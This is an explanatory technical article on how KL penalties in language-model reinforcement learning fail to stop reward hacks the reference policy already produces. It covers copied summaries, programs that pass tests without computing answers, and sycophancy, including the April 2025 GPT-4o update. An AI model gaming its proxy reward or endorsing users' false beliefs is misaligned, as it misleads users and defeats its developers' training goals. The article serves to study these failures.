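# Reward hacks a KL penalty barely charges, and flaws it preserves from the reference policy

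## What is a KL penalty meant to do, and how can it fail close to the reference policy?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

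In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on their choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as a test suite or an answer checker computes the score. Both scores are proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designers want and contain errors. For example, a reward model may score flattery slightly too high, or a test suite may pass a program that works only on the tested cases. Reinforcement learning increases whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that scores well only because of an error. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal.

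A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. A policy is anything that chooses actions, and here it is a model that chooses text. The reference may be the base model, a supervised fine-tuned model or an earlier checkpoint. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

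### The objective and its optimum

The penalty needs a measure of how far the trained model has moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference policy's probability of the same response. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

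With natural logarithms, the log ratio is measured in nats. A response that the trained model produces about 2.7 times as often as the reference has a log ratio of one nat, and one that it produces about 22,000 times as often has a log ratio of ten. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a practical shortcut for estimating the divergence, which is to sample a response from the model in training and subtract its log probability under the reference from its log probability under the trained model. The divergence averages the log ratio over the trained model's own outputs, so it grows large when that model often writes text that the reference would almost never write.

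Training then maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the penalty's strength. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference, and β = 0 removes the penalty. The value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged.

This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

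Here r is the proxy reward. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective as β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the one best policy.

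Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks the model to confirm it. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, the model can only agree, correct the user, or produce one specific string of gibberish. The reward model scores agreement slightly higher than correction, and it scores the gibberish far too highly.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
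|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 60% | 1.0 | 48% | 17% | 1% |
| Agrees with the user | 40% | 1.5 | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Gibberish | 1 in 100 million | 3.0 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 119,000 | 7% |

At β = 0.25, the multipliers are about 55 for the correction, 403 for the agreement and 163,000 for the gibberish. The gibberish starts with such a small probability that it remains negligible even after the largest increase, while agreement rises from 40% to 83%. The reward gap, meaning the difference in proxy reward between two responses to the same prompt, is two points between gibberish and correction. The gap between agreement and correction is only half a point, but it changes what the user reads, and the larger gap does not.

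Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another equal their odds under the reference policy times exp(reward gap/β). For a pass/fail reward, this rule gives a pass rate of e^c q / (1 − q + e^c q), where q is the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt. If a pass has reward 1 and a failure 0, c is 1/β. The formula appears in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of text-to-image models that calls the reference policy the "base model". With β = 0.25, a pass rate of 20% under the reference policy rises to about 93%.

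Real training only approximates this optimum. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the optimal policy by drawing many samples from the reference and reweighting them. Their trained model still fell well short of that estimate after training on two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO adds its estimate of the divergence to the training loss, and the paper shows that this produces a biased gradient, so the algorithm does not exactly optimise the stated objective. Dymetman adds that a real network may be unable to represent π_opt at all, in which case lowering β can push it towards a handful of passing answers. The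 formula is therefore a better guide to which responses become more common relative to others than to their exact frequencies after a given run.

### Where the penalty came from, and who still uses it

Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control. Researchers had tried it on dialogue agents before Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a pretrained language model in 2019. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it for coherence and relevance, because the human labellers judged only style.

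In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, a model trained without a KL penalty continued a passage about a woman's love with fragments such as "easily easily easily!", and produced nearly the same string on a second attempt. The classifier presumably scored this as very positive.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they set a target divergence and let β vary. After each update, a controller measured how far the current divergence was above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, and clipped that fraction to ±0.2. It then multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the clipped fraction, so β rose by up to 2% when the divergence was too high and fell by up to 2% when it was too low. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description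 and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Each target is a KL budget, the total divergence allowed for the trained model. A fixed β also implies a KL budget, but researchers don't know its size until the run ends.

Practitioners have since returned to fixed penalty coefficients, and some have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, usually with an instruction-tuned model as the reference. In RLVR, by contrast, Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes many recipes for reasoning models with no KL term, and lists Moonshot AI's Kimi models K2 to K3 among those trained without one. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another open model, explains that the term was removed from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the standard objective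 and then sets β to zero.

Others keep the penalty but limit its use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength differs by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the penalty only to tokens for which the reward signal is exactly zero, so that it constrains the model only where the reward gives no direction. These recipes are public, but frontier laboratories mostly do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty on their closed models, or at what β.

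Lambert explains the retreat from KL penalties by arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That may well be right about gibberish, which rarely passes a test suite, but it is less reassuring about wrong programs that do pass. The starting model also still matters without a penalty (β = 0), because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to where it began.

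### Two failures near the reference policy

The penalty works well against drift. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and masses of special characters as typical signs of a model that has optimised too hard. A competent reference policy almost never produces these, so they can become common only if the log ratio is large, and the loss from the penalty then soon outweighs the gain in reward. Nobody needs to know in advance which gibberish the reward model scores too highly, because nearly all gibberish is improbable under the reference policy. This advantage explains why the method spread.

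An accident at OpenAI shows that a KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent even when its responses are bad. A code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and training kept pulling the model towards natural language while it optimised for the worst ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

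A low-divergence exploit is a reward hack that adds little KL divergence because the reference policy already produces it with non-negligible probability. In the table, for example, the reference agrees with the mistaken user 40% of the time, so even a model that always agreed would have a log ratio of less than one nat on that response.

Ziegler and colleagues found something close to this in their summarisation experiments. Their reference policy, the pretrained GPT-2, began about 10% of its summaries of news articles by copying the article's first three words. After reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, the model did so in 78% of summaries, and it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Whether this counts as a hack is debatable. The researchers note that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries from each model, 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared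 with 6 of the reference policy's. But labellers also preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick substitute for checking quality. In either case, the reference policy already copied sometimes, and the KL penalty did not prevent training from making copying much more common.

The other failure, an inherited flaw, can occur even when the reward's ranking contains no error. It is an undesirable behaviour of the reference policy that is still present after training. A coding model might often build database queries by pasting in whatever the user typed, which lets an attacker run their own commands. If the tests check only whether a program returns the right records, safe and unsafe programs both pass and the reward gap between them is zero. Because exp(0) is 1, their relative odds at the optimum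 are the same as under the reference policy. Dymetman illustrates the general case with five possible responses, three of which pass. The passing responses have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As β approaches zero, these become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the probabilities of the two failing responses fall to zero. Training doubles the probability of each passing response without changing their proportions. If the second passing response were the unsafe program, it would still be 2.2 times as common as the first, and users would receive it twice as often as before.

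A flaw can also survive when the reward favours a better response. Suppose the better response scores one point higher, β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The multiplier of 22,000 raises that to about 2%, leaving the flawed response with the other 98%. The same arithmetic kept the gibberish rare in the table.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. The prior measures how often the reference policy would write a given response. Frequency is a good proxy for quality when the alternative is word salad, but a poor one when the choice is between a correction and polite agreement, or between a safe program and an unsafe one, because a reference policy trained on human text and examples produces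 plenty of both. The penalty therefore discourages a rare improvement more than a common mistake. The only term in the objective that can distinguish the two by quality is the proxy reward, whose errors were the reason for adding the penalty.

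## How much does the penalty charge for a reward hack?

The KL penalty for a hack depends mainly on how often the reference policy already produces it. For a single prompt, we can divide all possible responses into those that use a particular hack and those that don't. Summed over every wording, the hack has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained model. We want the smallest KL divergence that takes the hack rate from p to q.

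### The least a hack can cost

A model's probability of giving a response equals its probability of choosing that class, times its probability of choosing that response within the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the divergence splits into separate terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q × D_hack + (1 − q) × D_other.

D_hack is the divergence between the two models' choices among versions of the hack, given that both are hacking. D_other is the same quantity for the remaining responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, separate correct from incorrect answers in the same way in their mathematical model of GRPO. Neither D_hack nor D_other can be negative, and both are zero if the trained model keeps the reference policy's proportions within each class. The least cost is therefore

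C(p, q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the trained model always hacks, q is 1 and the cost is log(1/p).

Always agreeing with the user who was wrong about the Great Wall gives a KL divergence of only 0.92 nats, because the reference policy already agrees 40% of the time. In the summarisation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, copied openings rose from 10% to 78%, which required a divergence of at least 1.3 nats, or a penalty of at least 0.13 points of reward at their β of 0.1. Because the divergence grows logarithmically as a hack gets rarer under the reference policy, a hack that is ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats.

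Length does not appear in the formula, even though the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), and a long response has more of them. To see why, suppose the trained model always hacks, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference policy does when it hacks. At any point in a response, the reference policy has some probability of going on to hack. Each token multiplies that probability by some factor, and the token's log ratio is the logarithm of that factor. The probability starts at p and ends at 1, so the log ratios add up to log(1/p) whether the response has five tokens or five thousand. If p is 0.0001 and the opening line of a program determines whether it will hack, the log ratios add up to 9.2 nats over that line and are zero after it.

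The formula gives a minimum KL divergence, and an actual run may go well above it, partly because a model rarely preserves the reference policy's proportions exactly. If the reference policy spreads a hack evenly over 1,000 wordings and the trained model settles on one, D_hack is log(1,000), which adds 6.9 nats. Length does matter here, since any particular long text is usually much less probable than a particular short one. Rad and colleagues show that in their model, without a penalty, one kind of correct answer eventually takes all the probability, normally the kind that was most common at the start. The same would presumably happen among different versions of an accepted hack. Dymetman explains that a small β can have a similar effect when there is a penalty, because a network can easily learn to produce one accepted text by favouring a single token at each position. Changes to the network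 can also affect unrelated responses and raise D_other.

### A hack that starts at one in 10,000

If a hack has p = 0.0001 and earns 1 more point of reward than an honest failure, a model that always hacks has a KL divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.46, so the model gains 0.54 overall. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.92 and the gain is 0.08. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.84, and a model that always hacked would do worse than one that never did.

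The model can also hack some of the time. Differentiating C(p, q) gives the cost of a small further increase in the hack rate:

log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)).

The best hack rate q is where β times this quantity equals the reward gap. Solving for q gives the closed-form optimum, in which the odds of hacking are the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). For p = 0.0001 and a reward gap of 1, the optimal rate is about 99.998% at β = 0.05, 69% at β = 0.1 and 1.5% at β = 0.2. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities with the same reward gap.

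| Reference probability of the hack | Cost of always hacking | Optimal rate at β = 0.05 | Optimal rate at β = 0.1 | Optimal rate at β = 0.2 | β at which the rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 94% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 60% | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 99.998% | 69% | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 nats | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.015% | 0.072 |
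| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 nats | 83% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.054 |

The last column gives the threshold β, below which the optimal policy hacks in most responses. It equals the reward gap divided by log((1 − p)/p). For the one-in-10,000 hack, the threshold is 0.109, and the optimal hack rate drops abruptly around it, from 90% at β = 0.088 to 10% at β = 0.143. Developers cannot compute the threshold in advance for a hack they have not thought of, since they know neither p nor the reward gap. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course gives 0.05 as the fixed β in open-instruct, an open training codebase. At that β, if the reward gap were 1 and training reached the optimum, even a one-in-100-million hack would appear in most responses.

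Rad and colleagues' model has a similar compromise between reward and penalty, in which the share of wrong answers settles between 0% and 100% for any β above zero. If the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, that share settles above the reference policy's and approaches 100% as β falls. They ran their experiments with β = 0, so they did not test these predictions.

The optimum also doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the hack. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples. A run that samples 1,000 responses per step would meet the one-in-10,000 hack about once every ten steps if it worked on every prompt, but only about once every thousand steps if it worked on 1% of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) found, in an experiment on school mathematics problems, that the success rate barely changed on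 prompts where the reference policy had never succeeded. A very rare hack may therefore stay rare because the model never samples it during training, even though the penalty would do little to stop it.

### An honest skill pays the same price

The formula doesn't depend on whether a response is honest. Suppose the reference policy finds a genuine solution to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the solution earns 1 more point than a failure. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces the solution 1.5% of the time, the same rate as for the hack. Lowering β to 0.05 raises both rates to nearly 100%.

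*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the same odds rule for image generators. In the paper's small simulated task with several clusters of high-reward outputs, a large β prevented the model from raising its reward, while a small β made it collapse onto too few clusters.

A single prompt may also allow both a hack and an honest solution. If the hack has a reference probability of 1 in 100, the solution has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and both pass the test, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 hacks 98.6% of the time and solves the problem 1% of the time. Because the two earn the same reward, the hack remains 100 times as likely as the solution at any value of β.

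### Why the cost barely shows in training logs

Developers usually see the divergence as an average over many prompts. If the one-in-10,000 hack works on 1% of prompts and the model always uses it there, it adds 9.2 nats on those prompts but only 0.09 nats to the mean. That is about 1.5% of the smaller KL budget Ziegler and colleagues used. Lambert says practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. An extra 0.09 nats would not stand out, particularly when the model is also learning legitimate behaviour that adds several nats.

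Averaging over tokens makes the divergence even harder to see. In a 500-token response, 9.2 nats is 0.018 nats per token. The logged average over both prompts and tokens would rise by less than 0.0002, even if a handful of tokens in each hacked response carried nearly all of the divergence. A developer who plotted the largest divergence on any prompt, or at any token, would be more likely to notice it.

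Averaging over all prompts does not change the size of the hack's penalty relative to its reward. On each prompt where the hack works, the reward rises by 1 point and the penalty by 9.2β. Averaging divides both by 100, so at β = 0.05 the mean reward rises by 0.01 and the mean penalty by 0.0046.

GRPO's length factor also leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, write out the original GRPO objective, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. That contribution contains both the reward term and the KL penalty, so for a 500-token response both shrink by a factor of 500. The factor does give short responses more weight in the update. An implementation that averaged the penalty over tokens but not the reward would in effect divide β by 500 for that response.

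### GRPO's standardised advantages lower the effective β

GRPO changes the balance between reward and penalty by scaling the rewards. It samples a group of responses for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the response's advantage, replaces the raw reward in the update. Mroueh calculates that with pass/fail rewards, if a fraction s of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each failure has −√(s/(1 − s)).

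Suppose one response in a group of eight uses the hack and the other seven fail without hacking. The hack's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, and each failure's is about −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation has therefore widened the reward gap from 1 to 3.0. GRPO does not divide its KL penalty by the standard deviation, so the penalty does not grow with the gap. In this group, a β of 0.2 restrains the hack only as much as a β of 0.066 would with raw rewards. The threshold for this hack was 0.109 with raw rewards, so a β of 0.2 would be enough to prevent it there but is too small here.

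*Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, proves that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward term relative to the KL penalty. According to the paper, if developers remove the division but keep the same β, the reward term shrinks, the KL penalty dominates and the policy stops improving. The paper therefore multiplies the reward term by a constant to restore the balance.

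How strongly a given β restrains a hack therefore depends on the algorithm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two popular variants and traces their main difference to the group standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. The same β would restrain a hack more in Dr. GRPO than in GRPO.

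Yao and colleagues describe the effect over a whole run. With a pass/fail reward and exact pass rates instead of estimates from small groups, GRPO's reward term amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √q, where q is now the model's pass rate on the prompt. This function rises from 0 to 3.14 as q goes from 0 to 1 and is steepest near the two ends. If the one-in-10,000 hack is the only way to pass, then at β = 0.2 the reward term outweighs the penalty at every pass rate, and the best policy hacks 100% of the time. With raw rewards and the same β, the best policy hacks 1.5% of the time.

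Rare behaviour gains the most from this scaling. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) estimates the divergence from the starting policy to the optimal policy when β is large. With raw pass/fail rewards, the leading term is p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is tiny when the initial pass rate p is near zero. With standardised rewards, it is 1/(2β²) for every pass rate, a 10,000-fold increase for our hack. The paper presents this as a benefit because it lets the model learn from hard questions, and it is a benefit when the rare behaviour is an honest skill.

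Small groups limit how much standardisation can stretch a reward gap. In a group of eight, a gap of 1 becomes 3.0 at most, whereas the exact-rate formula stretches it to 100 when the pass rate is one in 10,000. If no response in the group uses the hack and all of them fail, every advantage is zero and only the penalty acts. Real runs also fall short of the calculated optima. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems with GRPO at β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. For a prompt that starts at 21%, the idealised formula gives a rate close to 100%. The calculations show which way standardisation shifts the balance between reward and penalty, but they probably overstate how much the policy will change in a run of ordinary length.

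### Some KL estimators apply a different penalty from the intended one

Everything so far assumes that the training algorithm optimises the stated objective. GRPO does not quite do so, because of how it estimates the divergence from sampled responses. Shah and colleagues study two common estimators. K1 is the log ratio of each sampled token, log(π/π_ref). K3 is π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref), which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Both give the correct divergence on average, but training uses the estimator's gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, and this can be wrong on average even when the estimate itself is not.

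The gradient depends on where the developer puts the estimate. The developer can add it to the reward, where the algorithm treats it as part of the response's score, or directly to the loss, where the algorithm differentiates it. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Behaviour in training |
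|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β. The term only adds noise, which Shah and colleagues suggest causes the instability. GRPO's version trained stably, but models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the larger improvement was in mathematics, at 16% compared with 4% in science. Shah and colleagues cannot yet explain the gap. Because they treated their checker as error-free, their results concern accuracy and stability, and they did not measure whether the biased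 estimators allowed more reward hacks.

The form of GRPO's bias gives some reason to expect that they would. Shah and colleagues show that K3 in the loss behaves like a penalty on the forward KL divergence at each token. The forward divergence averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's outputs, whereas the intended penalty averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's. The forward divergence becomes large when the trained model almost never does something that the reference policy often does. A model that hacks 80% of the time and fails without hacking 20% of the time still produces the reference policy's usual outputs fairly often, so its forward divergence is small, however rare the hack used to be.

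*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under a forward KL penalty, the highest-reward strategy's share at the optimum is at least 1 − β(1 − p)/gap, where p is its share under the reference policy and gap is its lead in reward over the next-best strategy. For the one-in-10,000 hack at β = 0.2, this bound is 80%, whereas the hack's share under the intended penalty would be 1.5%. The bound hardly changes if the hack is a thousand times rarer, so a low reference probability, which is the main protection against gibberish, gives almost no protection against the hack. These results apply to GRPO most directly when a single token at the start of the response decides whether the model will hack. The comparison uses raw rewards, and standardising them would increase the hack's share further.

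Yao and colleagues identify a further gap in GRPO's penalty when a decision takes several tokens. An early token can lead the model into text that the reference policy would rarely write. The correct gradient also counts that later divergence against the early token, but GRPO's loss counts only each token's own term. For example, a coding model might begin by reading the test file, which the reference policy also does often, and then write a program that returns the expected outputs without computing them. GRPO's penalty would act on the improbable lines of the program but not on the earlier step of reading the test file. Yao and colleagues correct this by summing the log ratios from each token to the end of the response and subtracting β times that sum from the token's advantage. In their main experiment with a large model, on mathematical reasoning, the correction raised the share of problems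 solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the model drifted less from the reference policy than with the usual loss-side penalty.

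## Why can sycophancy grow under a KL penalty?

A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief, as in the Great Wall example. Some researchers also count flattery and emotional validation as sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider only false beliefs and exclude mistakes the model would make even if the user had expressed no view. They trace sycophancy from the people who rate responses, through the reward model, to the trained policy.

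Training can often make a model more sycophantic without moving it far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy endorses a particular false belief in 30% of its responses, and training raises this to 90%. The KL divergence is then at least 0.79 nats, which at β = 0.05 is a penalty of 0.04 points of reward. The optimal policy agrees 90% of the time if agreement earns 0.15 points more than correction. A hack found in one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses would need a reward gap of 0.57 points to reach the same rate.

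A gap of 0.15 in the other direction would cut agreement from 30% to 2%. So whether sycophancy grows depends on which kind of response gets the higher proxy reward, and the penalty does little to stop a change in either direction.

### When does optimisation raise agreement?

Shapira and colleagues start from the closed-form optimum. They call the reference policy the "base policy", and their β is the inverse of the penalty strength. With β as the penalty strength, their main theorem is

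change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

A is 1 if a response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance over the reference policy's responses, which is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). The optimal policy's agreement rate is the reference policy's average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference policy's agreement rate, which is its average of A, leaves Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z, because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages.

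The theorem becomes easier to use if we split the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the reference policy's agreement rate, and let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of exp(r/β) within the two groups. Then

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z.

Agreement rises exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. In the example, p is 0.3 and exp(0.15/0.05) is about 20.1, so we can set m_correct to 1 and m_agree to 20.1. Z is then about 6.7, and agreement rises by 0.21 × 19.1 / 6.7, or about 0.6, from 30% to about 90%.

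With a strong penalty, the change in how often the model agrees is close to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by β, so whichever group scores higher on average becomes more common. With a weak penalty, a few extreme scores can matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For a numerical example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are written well enough to score 3. Agreement scores much higher on average. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 70% of the time at β = 1 but only 3% of the time at β = 0.25, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh everything else. Similarly, a few very highly scored agreeing responses can make a model sycophantic under a weak penalty even if corrections score better on average.

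### Why an undecided reference policy shifts the most

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the reference policy nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. The table gives the optimal agreement rate at β = 0.05 for several starting rates, assuming the same gap between every agreeing response and every correction.

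| Reference agreement rate | Correction ahead by 0.15 | Agreement ahead by 0.05 | Agreement ahead by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 23% | 69% |
| 30% | 2% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 31% | 96% | 99% |

When agreeing earns 0.05 more reward than not agreeing, agreement increases most on prompts where the reference policy is fairly undecided. A 30% agreement rate rises by 24 points and a 50% rate by 23 points, while a 1% rate barely changes.

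A low starting probability of agreement, p, protects less as the reward gap grows relative to β, because Z also depends on p. When agreement earns 0.15 more reward, the probability of agreement rises most on prompts where the reference policy usually corrects the user and agrees only about 18% of the time. As with rare hacks, a low starting probability protects well against a small bias in the reward, but not against a large one at a low β.

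### How raters' preferences become a reward gap

When developers fit a reward model, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose response 1 over response 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. The difference r₁ − r₂ is then the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer response 1.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can separate the mean rewards of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each such pair, then average these log odds, weighting each pair by how often the reference policy would produce it. They prove that this average equals the gap in mean reward if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

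When β is small, even a very slight rater bias is enough to make sycophancy grow. A reward gap of 0.15 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 54% of the time. If every mixed pair had those odds and developers used the reward without rescaling it, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would agree 90% of the time on prompts where the reference policy agreed 30% of the time. The optimal policy's odds of agreeing equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 20 here.

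Real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the error from a poor fit. If the raters' and the reward model's preference probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's are off by one percentage point on average, the reward gap could be as much as 0.11 smaller than the raters' average log odds. The reward is therefore still guaranteed to favour agreement on average if the raters' average log odds in favour of agreement exceed 0.11.

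They also show that a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee that agreement has a higher average reward than correction. Suppose that in raters' comparisons, 95% of agreeing responses each beat any correction with probability 60%, and the other 5% do so with probability one in 10,000. Agreement then wins 57% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.08 lower than that of correction. Optimizing this reward would reduce sycophancy only under an extremely strong KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy avoids the 5% that raters almost never choose and agrees with the user in the ways they tend to prefer.

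In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found evidence that raters favour responses that agree with the user. They studied 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected to train assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

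No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. If an agreeing response won 56% of comparisons, the reward gap would still be 0.24, enough at β = 0.05 to raise agreement from 30% to 98%. But the estimate is for responses that are alike in every other respect. A response that endorses a false belief is also less truthful, and raters favoured truthfulness too, so the net reward gap on a particular prompt could be positive or negative.

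Sharma and colleagues compared sycophantic responses with corrections on 266 common misconceptions, using the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For each misconception, they selected a persuasive sycophantic response from 4,096 samples. The reward model scored it above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The reward gap seems to depend heavily on how well the correction is written and whether the rater can tell that the user is wrong.

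Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are common, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which goes well beyond agreeing with false claims. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

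*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation for a sycophantic model update. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

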